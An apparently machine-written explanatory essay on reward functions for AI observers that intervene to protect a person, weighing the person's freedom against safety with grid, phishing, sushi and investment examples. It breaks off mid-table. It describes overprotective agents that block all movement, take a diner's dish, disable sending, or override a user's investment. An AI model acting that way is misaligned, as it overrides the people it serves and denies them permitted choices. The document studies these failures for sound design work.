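# Reward functions for intervention that balance an actor's freedom against safety

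## What is an intervention problem, and why would its reward include freedom?

Phishing is a fraud in which an attacker poses as a trusted source, such as a bank or employer, and asks for a password or other personal information. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025, more than for any other kind of internet crime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

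Weerawardhana (2021), in *Helping Humans and Agents Avoid Undesirable Consequences with Models of Intervention*, describes a phishing attack that needs the recipient's help. The attacker sends an email, which by itself steals nothing. The theft happens only later, when the recipient follows the link, normally a harmless thing to do, and types the password into the attacker's page. A program guarding the recipient could prevent every such theft by blocking the inbox, but that would also stop the recipient from reading email, the activity that exposes them to the attack and that they want to continue.

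In an intervention problem, an *actor* pursues a goal while an *observer* watches and can interfere before harm occurs, with anything from a hint to an outright block. The actor might be a driver who does not know that the road ahead is damaged, or someone learning new software. In most research on the subject, the actor is a person and the observer is a machine.

Researchers in AI planning often use a *reward function* to specify what an agent such as the observer should try to achieve. The function gives a number to each state and action, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total. The observer's reward should clearly include keeping the actor from harm. It is much less settled whether it should also include the actor's freedom, and how to write that freedom into the function.

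### The formal problem

The standard definition comes from Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts (2022), in *Models of Intervention*. Each time the actor wants to do something, the observer faces a decision with six ingredients:

- a model of the environment, which lists the possible facts, the starting state, and what each action requires and changes;
- the desirable state, *d*, which the actor wants to reach;
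- the undesirable state, *u*, which the observer wants the actor to avoid;
- the history of actions the observer has accepted so far;
- the presented action, which the actor would like to take next and has not yet taken;
- a set of projected remaining plans, each of which leads from the presented action to *u*, or to *u* and *d* together.

The observer outputs a single word, Yes to intervene or No to let the action pass. On a No, the presented action joins the history and the world moves to its next state. The episode lasts until the actor reaches *d*.

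Weerawardhana and colleagues also distinguish two ways an action can matter. Some actions bring about *u* immediately, so the observer has to stop them at once. Others are part of a longer sequence that ends with both *d* and *u* true, which gives the observer time to intervene.

The model relies on several simplifying assumptions. The observer sees everything and knows both *d* and *u*. Actions always have their expected effects. The actor does not know about *u* and keeps presenting actions from the original plan even after the observer has objected, which is odd for a model of people. Under that last assumption, a Yes never changes what the actor does next, so a needless Yes does not reduce the actor's freedom within the model. It counts only as a false alarm when the researchers score the observer's accuracy.

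### Why recognising the goal is not enough

One shortcut is to infer the actor's goal and intervene if it is *u*. The field of goal recognition studies the first step. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines goal recognition as inferring an observed agent's goal from a partial sequence of its actions.

One influential method compares the costs of plans. For each candidate goal $G$ and observed actions $O$, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compute

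$$\Delta(G,O) = \text{cost}(G \text{ with } O) - \text{cost}(G \text{ without } O),$$

the price of the cheapest plan for $G$ that includes the observed actions, minus the price of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does not. A small or negative difference means that someone pursuing $G$ would have good reason to act this way. If all goals start out equally probable, the likeliest goal is the one with the smallest difference. The method does its own job well. In a computer-intrusion domain with fifteen candidate goals on average, the true goal ranked among the likeliest in every test problem, even when the recogniser saw only a tenth of the actor's actions.

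Weerawardhana and colleagues distinguish an actor who is aiming for *u* from one who, like a phishing victim, brings it about unwittingly while pursuing *d*. They use a small example to show how the second case causes problems for a recogniser.

An actor walks across a grid from cell W1 to cell Z3, moving only horizontally and vertically. At Y3 there is a pit that the actor cannot see. Here *d* is being at Z3, and *u* is being at Y3. Every shortest route takes five moves, three along the letters and two along the numbers, and the actor can make them in ten orders. Six of the ten routes cross the pit, because the actor can reach Y3 in four moves in six ways, and Z3 is one step further. The other four routes enter Z3 from Z2. An actor who picks among the shortest routes at random has a 60% chance of falling in.

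Suppose the actor goes through X1, Y1 and Y2. The table shows the plan-cost calculation that Weerawardhana and colleagues report, alongside a count of the shortest routes still open.

| Actor now at | Cost difference for *u* | Cost difference for *d* | Recogniser's verdict | Shortest routes left | Of these, through the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | No decision | 6 | 3 |
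| Y1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | No decision | 3 | 1 |
| Y2 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | No decision | 2 | 1 |
| Y3 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | Too late | 1 | 1 |

The differences stay at zero because every step the actor takes lies on some shortest route to the pit and on some shortest route to Z3, while other equally short routes avoid the observed steps. The recogniser's final probabilities are therefore the same as its initial ones.

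Better starting probabilities do not fix the recogniser. The actor does not want to fall into a pit, so an accurate prior for *u* is close to zero. With that prior, the recogniser will assign a probability close to 1 to Z3 being the actor's goal at every step, including the fatal one. That is correct, but the observer needs to know what will happen to the actor on the way there.

Goal recognition works better when *d* and *u* are further apart. In a second example, the actor stacks lettered blocks to spell CUP, but a competitor puts a T block, which the actor cannot see, on top of the P. The actor then adds U and C and ends up with CUT. Plan costs do separate the goals here. The recogniser favours CUP after two actions and switches to CUT at the third, when the competitor places the hidden block, which is when the observer should intervene. The case against goal recognition therefore applies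 only when the safe and harmful plans share most of their steps. Phishing is one such case, because a reader takes nearly all the same steps to reach a genuine message as to reach a fraudulent one.

### Where freedom comes in

Looking at the projected plans catches what the recogniser misses but creates a new difficulty. Taken literally, the 2022 definition requires the observer to refuse any presented action from which a projected plan leads to *u*. On the grid, the actor can first move to X1, after which three of the six shortest routes cross the pit, or to W2, after which three of the four do. The observer must refuse both moves, so the actor never leaves W1.

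That actor is perfectly safe. Weerawardhana and colleagues instead trained classifiers to pick out the critical actions, and they describe a trade-off between intervening and leaving the actor some freedom to pursue *d*. On the grid, allowing more freedom looks very good. An observer can let the actor wander as far as Y2 and refuse only the step into Y3. The detour through Z2 is no longer than the route it replaces, so the actor loses one option but no time. However, the observer gives up its safety margin. If it is slow, or mistaken about where the pit is, nothing else prevents the actor from falling.

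Someone who cares only about safety also has a reason to value the actor's freedom. Weerawardhana and colleagues point out that people who get too many false alarms may become frustrated and turn the intervention off, which leaves them unprotected. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, but if it happens at all often, an observer that ignores the actor's freedom will do badly on safety as well.

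### Rewards, policies and what the observer cannot see

A Yes-or-No function cannot represent how bad each outcome is, so rewards are the natural next step. They can express that one needless interruption is a nuisance, that fifty are intolerable, and that a stolen password is worse than either.

The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some *state*, which for the email reader would include which messages have arrived, which of them are fraudulent and what the reader has clicked. The agent chooses an *action*, receives a *reward* $R(s,a)$ that depends on the state and the action, and the world moves, perhaps at random, to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state is the total reward it can expect,

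$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, when it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

"Partially observable" means that the agent does not observe the state directly, but uses clues to maintain a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in. This fits real interventions far better than the 2022 definition, in which the observer sees everything. A mail program can detect that someone has clicked a link, but not whether the page behind it is genuine, or whether the reader already knows it is fake and is just curious.

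In the pit example, a reward for safety alone would be −100 if the actor falls in and 0 otherwise. An observer that holds the actor at W1 forever and one that blocks only the step into Y3 both score 0, so the two get the same reward. But if the second observer misses that step one time in a hundred, its expected score for an actor bound for the pit drops to −1, and holding the actor at W1 becomes the better policy. Any uncertainty therefore favours holding the actor in place, unless the reward also includes a term for the actor's freedom.

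### A reward with no place for freedom

A POMDP for an observer and an actor already existed when the 2022 definition appeared. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) criticized the usual assumption in goal recognition that the observer is passive, gives up nothing by watching, and has nothing else to do. Their example is a household robot that must clean the bathroom and fetch food while working out which door a person is about to leave by, so that it can open that door. Watching the person takes time away from the chores.

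Their observer has three kinds of action, and its reward charges for each kind separately:

$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_P(s_P,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is part of the observer's own task}\\ -c_O(s_P,s_T,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is a look at the actor}\\ -c_D(s_P,s_T,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is a decision about the actor's goal}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_P$ is the observer's state and $s_T$ is the actor's, and a negative cost is a gain. In one test domain, the actor walks along a corridor of 21 doors towards a target door that only the actor knows, and waits there until the observer opens it remotely. The observer gains 10 for each step of its own work, gains 0 for idling, and loses 2 for each look at the actor. It gains 100 for opening the right door while the actor is standing at it, and loses 100 for any other attempt to open a door.

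Under the best policy, the observer works for a few steps and then looks. It opens the door if the actor is waiting and otherwise goes back to work before looking again. This policy earned an average reward of 205.3 over 1,000 simulated runs. An observer that ignored the actor earned 157.1, and one that neglected its own work earned 68.1. So the reward leads the observer to time its looks well, as Amato and Baisero intended.

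This reward function has no term that directly represents the actor's freedom. The closest is the 100 points for opening the right door, which benefits the actor, but the observer earns those points for a correct guess at the right moment. No term penalizes the observer for the steps an actor spends waiting at a closed door, and an actor who arrives just after the observer looks will wait there until the observer looks again. The reward also doesn't depend on how many doors the actor could have chosen or whether the actor could have managed without help, and it doesn't include an undesirable state.

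The general model lacks more than a reward term. The actor's next state depends only on the actor's own state and action, so the observer cannot warn, redirect or block anyone, and a penalty for interfering would have no effect. The doors in the corridor are the one exception. Turning the model into an intervention problem would require new observer actions that change what the actor can do, a state *u* to keep the actor out of, and a reward that weighs the actor's freedom against keeping it out of *u*.

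The more recent version moves further away. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, object that the 2019 rewards were designed by hand, and they derive one from the observer's beliefs instead. If $b(g)$ is the probability the observer gives to goal $g$, the reward at each step is

$$R = \sum_{g} b(g)^2 .$$

With two candidate goals, this reward is 0.5 when the observer has no idea which one the actor wants, 0.82 when it is 90% sure, and 1 when it is certain. The reward depends only on how sure the observer is. Zhang and colleagues assume that the actor is unaware of the observer and unaffected by it, and they leave relaxing that assumption to future work. If their observer watched the grid already certain that the actor wants Z3, it would receive the full reward of 1 at every step, including the step into the pit.

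### The suggestion of 2022

In their review of related work, Weerawardhana and colleagues consider dropping two of their assumptions, that the effects of actions are certain and that the observer sees everything. They write that planning methods like Amato and Baisero's might then be needed, but with different reward functions, such as one that takes account of the "freedom of the actor to reach his goal while ensuring safety". They give no formula for this reward, no definition of freedom and no experiment to test the idea, and they leave the extension as future work.

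The phrase is also ambiguous. One reading is that the observer should earn something when the actor reaches *d*. Adding 10 points for arriving at Z3 to the safety-only reward fixes the worst problem, because holding the actor at W1 now forfeits those points. But an observer that forces the actor along one fixed route, through Y1, Z1 and Z2, collects the 10 points and never risks the pit. It scores as well as an observer that leaves all four safe routes open and lets the actor choose. Both observers respect freedom equally if it means reaching Z3, but if it means having a say in the route, the first has taken nearly all of it away, and no term in the reward measures that loss.

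*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a related system in which the actor is a software agent that carries out tasks on the web and runs into deceptive pages. When the observer, Veer, predicts that the agent's next action will have a consequence nobody authorised, it first writes down an objective in three parts: what in the current state is responsible, what conditions would remove the problem, and what existing progress on the task must stay intact. It then plans the whole correction to meet those requirements before changing anything. The third part protects something that matters to the actor, but as a fixed requirement rather than a quantity that Veer could trade against safety. It covers the progress the actor has already made, which is narrower than the choices the actor still has.

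## What could freedom and safety mean in such a reward?

A reward function needs one number for freedom and another for safety, but each word could refer to several quantities. The choice of quantities can change which of two observers scores better.

Suppose the observer on the grid knows about the pit at Y3 and follows one of two rules. The *late rule* refuses only the step into Y3. The *early rule* also refuses steps into W3 and X3, which are harmless squares, but every shortest route from them to Z3 crosses the pit. Both rules block the same six of the ten shortest routes, but they can stop the actor at different squares. Three of the six routes enter the pit from Y2, where the detour through Z2 adds no moves. The other three enter it from X3. Under the late rule, an actor at X3 has to go back to X2 and around through Y2 and Z2, which makes seven moves in total instead of five. The early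 rule turns the actor away before X3, while a five-move route is still open.

To compare the rules numerically, we assume that the actor picks one of the ten shortest routes at random. After a refusal, it never tries the refused square again and picks at random among the quickest remaining routes.

### Absence of interference

The simplest idea is that people are free when nobody stops them. Philosophers call this *negative liberty*, a term Isaiah Berlin made famous in a 1958 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) contrasts it with *positive liberty*, which is control over one's own life. A driver who turns left and right through an empty town has negative liberty, but lacks positive liberty if an addiction to cigarettes is causing every turn and will make the driver miss an important appointment.

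A reward term for negative liberty could be $-N$, where $N$ is the number of refusals the actor meets. Under the late rule, six actors in ten meet one refusal and nobody meets a second, so the average is 0.60. Under the early rule, the same six meet at least one refusal, but some meet more, because an actor turned away from W3 may try X3 and then Y3. This raises the average to 0.78, so the late rule is better by this measure. If the actor steers continuously, the term could use the size of each correction instead of the number of refusals.

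If an observer's reward falls with each refusal, it can improve its score by discouraging the actor from wanting anything it would refuse. Philosophers long ago noticed the same flaw in defining freedom as being able to do what one actually wants. Under that definition, people can become freer by wanting less, and a perfectly contented slave is perfectly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of negative liberty therefore tie freedom to whatever a person *might* want to do. Counting the squares the observer keeps closed, whether or not the actor tries them, removes the observer's incentive to discourage wants. By this count, the late rule closes one square and the early rule closes three.

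The philosopher John Christman holds that positive liberty depends on how people form their desires, and that ignorance can undermine it just as manipulation can. An actor who steps into a hidden pit is unobstructed but hardly in control. A warning would give the actor more control without closing any squares. Berlin worried that when someone else decides what a person's "real" self wants, coercion can pass for liberation. If an observer's reward defined freedom as doing what a fully rational actor would do, the observer could count every block as a gain in freedom.

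### The extra cost of reaching one's own goal

Someone in a hurry may care less about refusals than about arriving on time. The corresponding measure is

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of reaching } d \text{ with the observer}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of reaching } d \text{ without it}].$$

Under the late rule, three actors in ten make two extra moves, so $\Delta C$ is 0.6 moves. Under the early rule, it is zero. This reverses the previous measure's ranking of the two observers, although the observers themselves have not changed.

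This measure fits the 2022 phrase about freedom to reach a goal quite closely, and it is easy to compute if the observer knows $d$. But it measures how well things go for the actor rather than how free the actor is. The observer that forces everyone along one fixed route also scores zero. Basteck and Lojkine (2025) make the general point in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* with the example of a benevolent master's slave, who may live well without having any say.

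### Counting the options left

Economists have tried to measure the say itself, by ranking menus according to how much choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms, which Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, explain with restaurant menus:

- **No choice is no choice.** Any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom, so $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$.
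- **More is freer.** A menu with two items offers more freedom than either item alone, so $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom. If $x$ is in neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succeq B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succeq B \cup \{x\}$.

Each axiom sounds harmless. Together with transitivity, they leave only one possible ranking:

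$$A \succeq B \iff |A| \geq |B|.$$

The menus {steak, lamb} and {risotto, salad} illustrate why. Steak alone and risotto alone offer equal freedom, so adding lamb to both makes {steak, lamb} equal to {risotto, lamb}. Lamb alone and salad alone are also equal, so adding risotto to both makes {risotto, lamb} equal to {risotto, salad}. The two original menus therefore offer equal freedom. Swapping one item for another never makes a difference, so only the number of items matters. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting principle "naive".

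On the grid, the answer depends on what counts as an item, and the axioms do not help decide that. If the items are shortest routes, the rules tie because each leaves four. If the items are squares where the actor can stand, the late rule leaves eleven of twelve and the early rule nine.

They also treat trivial options like important ones. Someone who can already travel by blue car gains as much freedom from the offer of an identical red car as from the offer of a train. Basteck and Lojkine partly fix this by counting two outcomes as one if a person would be indifferent between them under every preference that person might hold. The four safe routes to Z3 are then a single option if no actor could care which one they take, but they count separately if some actors might enjoy the view from Y1. Their method requires a list of the preferences an actor might have, which would be hard to build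 into a mail program.

The economist Amartya Sen made the more fundamental objection that counting options takes no account of what people want, so three dreadful dinners would offer more freedom than two good ones. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that when preferences are added to the count, the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's preferences agree with the freedom ranking wherever that ranking applies. A reward function assigns numbers, so its ranking is always transitive. It therefore has to settle disagreements between freedom and preference by giving each a weight, which the axioms don't specify.

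A larger menu can also harm an actor who cannot see the danger in one of its options. Basteck and Lojkine study *mechanisms*, rules that turn people's reported preferences into outcomes, and assume that nobody can do better by misreporting. They prove that, if any outcome might be someone's favourite, one mechanism always gives a person a larger menu than another exactly when it always gives that person an outcome at least as good. More freedom can't hurt in their setting, because the person always gets the best item on the menu. But an actor who cannot see the pit does not choose the best item, so putting Y3 back on the menu adds an option and exposes that actor to a 60% chance of falling in.

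Gekker and Piggins reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They imagine a diner who has never eaten monkfish and whose dinner someone else will pick at random from a menu, with unknown probabilities. If the diner dislikes uncertainty, adding monkfish makes the menu worse. Their axioms lead to an extreme rule that ranks menus only by how few uncertain items they contain. An email reader who cannot tell genuine links from fraudulent ones is partly in the diner's position, but can choose not to click.

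### Real capability

Sen instead asks what a person can actually achieve. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) describes his distinction between two aspects of freedom. The *opportunity aspect* is the real capability to achieve things one values, and the *process aspect* is choosing for oneself without interference. Cote also argues that options can be more or less accessible, so a measure should not treat each one as simply present or absent.

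A simple formula along these lines would be

$$F = \sum_{s} w_s \, P(\text{the actor reaches } s \text{ when trying to}),$$

where $w_s$ is the value the actor has reason to place on state $s$. On the grid, suppose the actor has a train to catch at Z3 in five moves. All actors make it under the early rule, but only 70% do under the late rule. Now suppose the actor would like to pick something up at W3. The late rule allows it and the early rule makes it impossible. Capability can favour either rule, and the weights decide which.

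The formula adds up separate states, but some choices, such as the angle of a steering wheel, are continuous. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) describes a proposal by Xu to measure the volume of an opportunity set, which avoids counting. Measuring volume still requires choosing a scale for each axis, so the problem of weights remains.

Other economists include choice directly in welfare. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, writes a person's welfare as $W_i(x_i, r_i, s)$, where $x_i$ is what the person consumes, $r_i$ is the person's rights to choose, and $s$ is the state of the surrounding institutions. The paper concerns markets that include autonomous AI systems, but one of its reasons for including $r_i$ also applies to observers. Satisfying a desire that someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one that the person formed, so an observer that steers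 the actor's wishes and then fulfils them should not get full credit. Perrier does not specify the form of the function, so the paper shows where autonomy could enter it but not how much weight autonomy should have.

### Nobody able to interfere at will

All the measures so far depend on what the observer does or would do. The philosopher Philip Pettit and other *republicans* (the term is unrelated to the American party) also care about what it *could* do. In Cote's account of the argument, if someone could easily stop you with impunity, you act only with that person's permission, which makes you subject to their will even if they never interfere.

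An observer that can refuse any step at will has this kind of power over the actor. By Pettit's standard, the actor is therefore unfree under both rules, even on days when it heads for Z2 and the observer refuses nothing.

There are two ways to turn the idea into a measure. Cote's measure is based on how robustly options are available, meaning how much the world would have to change before an option disappeared. If an observer leaves X3 open only because someone set a penalty to 5 instead of 4, X3's availability is very fragile. Basteck and Lojkine measure one person's power over another by the set of outcomes for the second person that would arise as the first person's preferences varied. On this measure, an observer running a fixed rule that its own wishes cannot affect has no power over the actor, but anyone who can edit the rule does.

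This is a difficulty for any attempt to write freedom into a reward, because a reward affects which available actions the observer chooses but doesn't remove any of them. Removing the observer's power to block, or fixing when it may use that power, changes the situation in a way that a larger penalty does not. An observer that could only issue warnings would come much closer to meeting Pettit's standard for freedom, but it couldn't stop an actor who ignored them. Whether the actor's consent would change this conclusion is a separate question.

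### Probability of harm and expected harm

Safety has a more obvious starting point, the probability that the actor reaches $u$. With a perfect observer, that probability is zero under both rules. If the observer misses one forbidden step in a hundred, about 6 actors in 1,000 reach $u$ under the late rule and about 4.5 under the early rule. The early rule is safer because some actors who set out through W3 or X3 switch to a safe route after the first refusal, and the others have to get past the observer again.

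A probability treats all harms alike. *Expected harm* multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it is and adds up the results:

$$H = \sum_{o} P(o) \, L(o),$$

where $L(o)$ is the loss from outcome $o$. On the grid this changes nothing, because there is only one pit. For an email reader, it makes a stolen bank password count for more than a stolen newsletter password.

Neither measure accounts for who caused the harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this omission with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so the expected harm is the same. Yet doctors prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

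### Harm compared with what would have happened

Richens and colleagues measure this difference by comparing the action taken, $a$, with a *default action*, $\bar{a}$. In context $x$ and with outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome that might have followed the default action, and $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default, counting a case as zero if they would have been worse off. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived without it.

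An agent can then maximize $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it avoids causing harm. Richens and colleagues illustrate the effect with an AI assistant that manages an investment for a user, Alice. She has put in $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can scale the investment by any factor from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the expected return scales the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which penalizes variance, never takes the certain $10 and instead shrinks or cancels the investment. An assistant that avoids causing harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

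The risk-averse assistant behaves like an overprotective observer. It cannot distinguish a loss that Alice risked from one that it caused, so it overrides her choice. A penalty for counterfactual harm applies when the assistant cancels an investment that would have paid off, so it protects some of Alice's freedom even though it is not defined in terms of freedom.

The idea also works outside toy examples. Richens and colleagues used a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole to find a dose that cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment effect.

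They also prove that objectives that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome can favour needlessly harmful actions. Under mild conditions, for each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes it favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. The usual reward $R(s,a)$ is such an objective. To avoid causing harm in this sense, an observer therefore needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise.

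The weak point is the choice of default. If the default on the grid is an observer that does nothing, neither rule harms anyone who only wants to reach Z3, because everyone it delays would otherwise have fallen into the pit. But an observer that sleeps through the whole episode also gets a perfect score of zero harm, since it leaves nobody worse off than the default would. If the default is the early rule instead, the sleeping observer causes much harm, and the late rule causes a little by making three actors in ten walk further. Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical practice as the default for judging medical negligence. By analogy, an observer's default should probably be what a competent observer would do, but that requires specifying competence first.

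Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect, in place of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the person ends up below the default utility;
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where a tip is normal, but not in a country where nobody expects one. For an observer whose job is to protect the actor, it seems reasonable to set the default at the actor arriving unhurt, so that an observer who sleeps through the actor's fall counts as causing harm.

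Their main example is an intervention. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Alerting the driver, Bob, would take 10 seconds, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. With a default utility of 1, steering into the fence harmed him, but it did not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would have left him at 0. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved and escaped. If the model includes alerting him as an option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. So the verdict on a takeover can depend on whether the designers included a warning among the observer's options.

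Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction would then have harmed nobody, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too slow to compute except in small models. Richens and colleagues' formula is more convenient for a reward function because it already gives an amount of harm. The other definition gives only a yes or no, so it also needs the method in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which builds on the same contrast between an action and its alternatives.

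### Reversibility, and the diner who loses a meal

A designer may not be able to list every harm in advance. One popular shortcut is to penalize irreversible changes, on the reasoning that a mistake matters less if it can be undone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied such penalties in small grid worlds. Their agent is software with its own task, and it is relevant here because it can interfere with a person while carrying out that task.

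They define how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there. The value is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never reach $y$. The simplest penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s_0)$, the difficulty of getting back to the start. It hits its maximum at the first irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* fixes this by averaging the loss over all states:

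$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big),$$

where $s'_t$ is a *baseline* state for comparison.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can be penalised for what someone else does, and so act to prevent it. In the Sushi environment, a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner, and the agent has to walk to a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the diner has eaten, the agent can never again reach a state with the dish intact, so its penalty goes up. To avoid this, the agent takes the dish away. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, it scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The simplest penalty did not cause the problem, but only because it was already at its maximum whatever the agent did.

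An observer guarding an inbox could go wrong in the same way. A sent message is hard to take back, so an observer whose reward penalized irreversible change would earn more reward by disabling the Send button.

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by changing the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The diner eats in that case too, so the agent is no longer penalized for the meal. But this baseline creates a new problem, which they call *offsetting*. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, and the agent is penalized for any difference from that outcome. They removed offsetting in their experiments by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, instead of doing nothing from the beginning.

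Two years later the group defined the problem formally. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a penalty or bonus creates an *interference incentive* if, with the reward for the agent's own task set to zero, some policy $\pi$ scores higher than the baseline policy $\pi'$:

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" gives the agent a bonus for still being able to carry out possible future tasks, but only up to what would have been possible under the baseline. The paper proves that this creates no incentive to interfere when actions have deterministic effects.

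Krakovna and colleagues also found a flaw in the step-by-step comparison. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back. The researchers therefore recommend running the baseline from the start. The agent then closes the door, but the same baseline led to offsetting in some of the 2018 tests, so neither version is safe in every case.

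The remedy also removes an observer's reason to prevent harm. Krakovna and colleagues reason that bad outcomes of the default are not the agent's side effects, which is fair for an agent on an errand. But on the grid, the actor falls by default, so an observer that compares the world with its own inaction has as little reason to prevent the fall as to take the sushi. Reversibility cannot separate the two cases, because both are irreversible things that a person does. They differ in that the diner wants to eat and the actor does not want to fall, which an observer has to learn from another source. An observer that uses empowerment, a measure of how far an actor's own actions can influence the future, also has to learn what the actor wants from another source.

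### Which measures conflict and which overlap

The table shows how the two rules compare, for an actor who only wants to reach Z3.

| Measure | Late rule | Early rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals per actor | 0.60 | 0.78 | Late |
| Squares still open | 11 | 9 | Late |
| Shortest routes still open | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Extra moves per actor | 0.6 | 0 | Early |
| Chance of reaching Z3 in five moves | 70% | 100% | Early |
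| Observer can block other steps at will | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Chance of a fall, if the observer misses 1 step in 100 | 0.60% | 0.45% | Early |
| Harm compared with no observer | 0 | 0 | Tie |

Freedom and safety conflict most sharply when freedom means leaving the actor alone and safety means a lower probability of harm. A fallible observer makes harm less likely by refusing earlier, but each earlier refusal also keeps the actor out of squares where no harm would have occurred.

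Freedom conflicts with safety much less often when it is measured by the extra cost of reaching the goal. Here the early rule is better for both, because an early refusal leads to a detour with less extra cost and adds a second line of defence. The two do conflict at the extreme, where an observer that holds the actor at W1 prevents every fall but also stops the actor from ever reaching the goal. A designer who defined freedom as low extra cost might therefore conclude that freedom and safety mostly agree, while one who counted refusals on the same grid would see a trade-off at nearly every step.

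Pettit's standard conflicts with any safety measure that depends on the observer's power to stop the actor by force. No choice of weights on freedom and safety will settle this, because the conflict is about what the observer has the power to do.

Other pairs overlap enough that a reward could count the same thing twice. Relative reachability is close to option counting, with states as the options, and it also gives trivial options the same weight as important ones. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people could supply weights for the states they care about, which would bring it closer to capability. But their formula measures the agent's ability to reach states rather than people's, which is why the penalty could treat a diner's meal as a loss.

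Capability and counterfactual harm overlap as well, since taking away something a person could have had and would have valued reduces their capability and increases counterfactual harm. If a reward had a separate term for each, an assistant that cancelled Alice's investment would be penalized twice for one decision. The assistant would then seem to respect Alice's freedom more than the designer intended, and might not intervene even when she was about to lose everything.

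## Can one reward function express both freedom and safety?

Suppose a designer has settled on one measure of freedom and one of harm. They still have to be combined, and the method of combination can matter as much as the measures. Take an observer with three possible policies, to which we assign some invented numbers:

| Policy | Chance of harm, $H$ | Freedom, $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0.20 | 1.0 |
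| Intervene at the edge | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Escort always | 0.01 | 0.3 |

A freedom of 1 means that the actor is as free as with no observer at all. There are four common ways to choose between such policies:

| Method | What the observer does | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximizes $F - \lambda H$ | The weight $\lambda$ |
| Safety constraint | Maximizes $F$ while keeping $H \le c$ | The limit $c$ |
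| Strict priority | Minimizes $H$, and uses $F$ only to break ties | Nothing |
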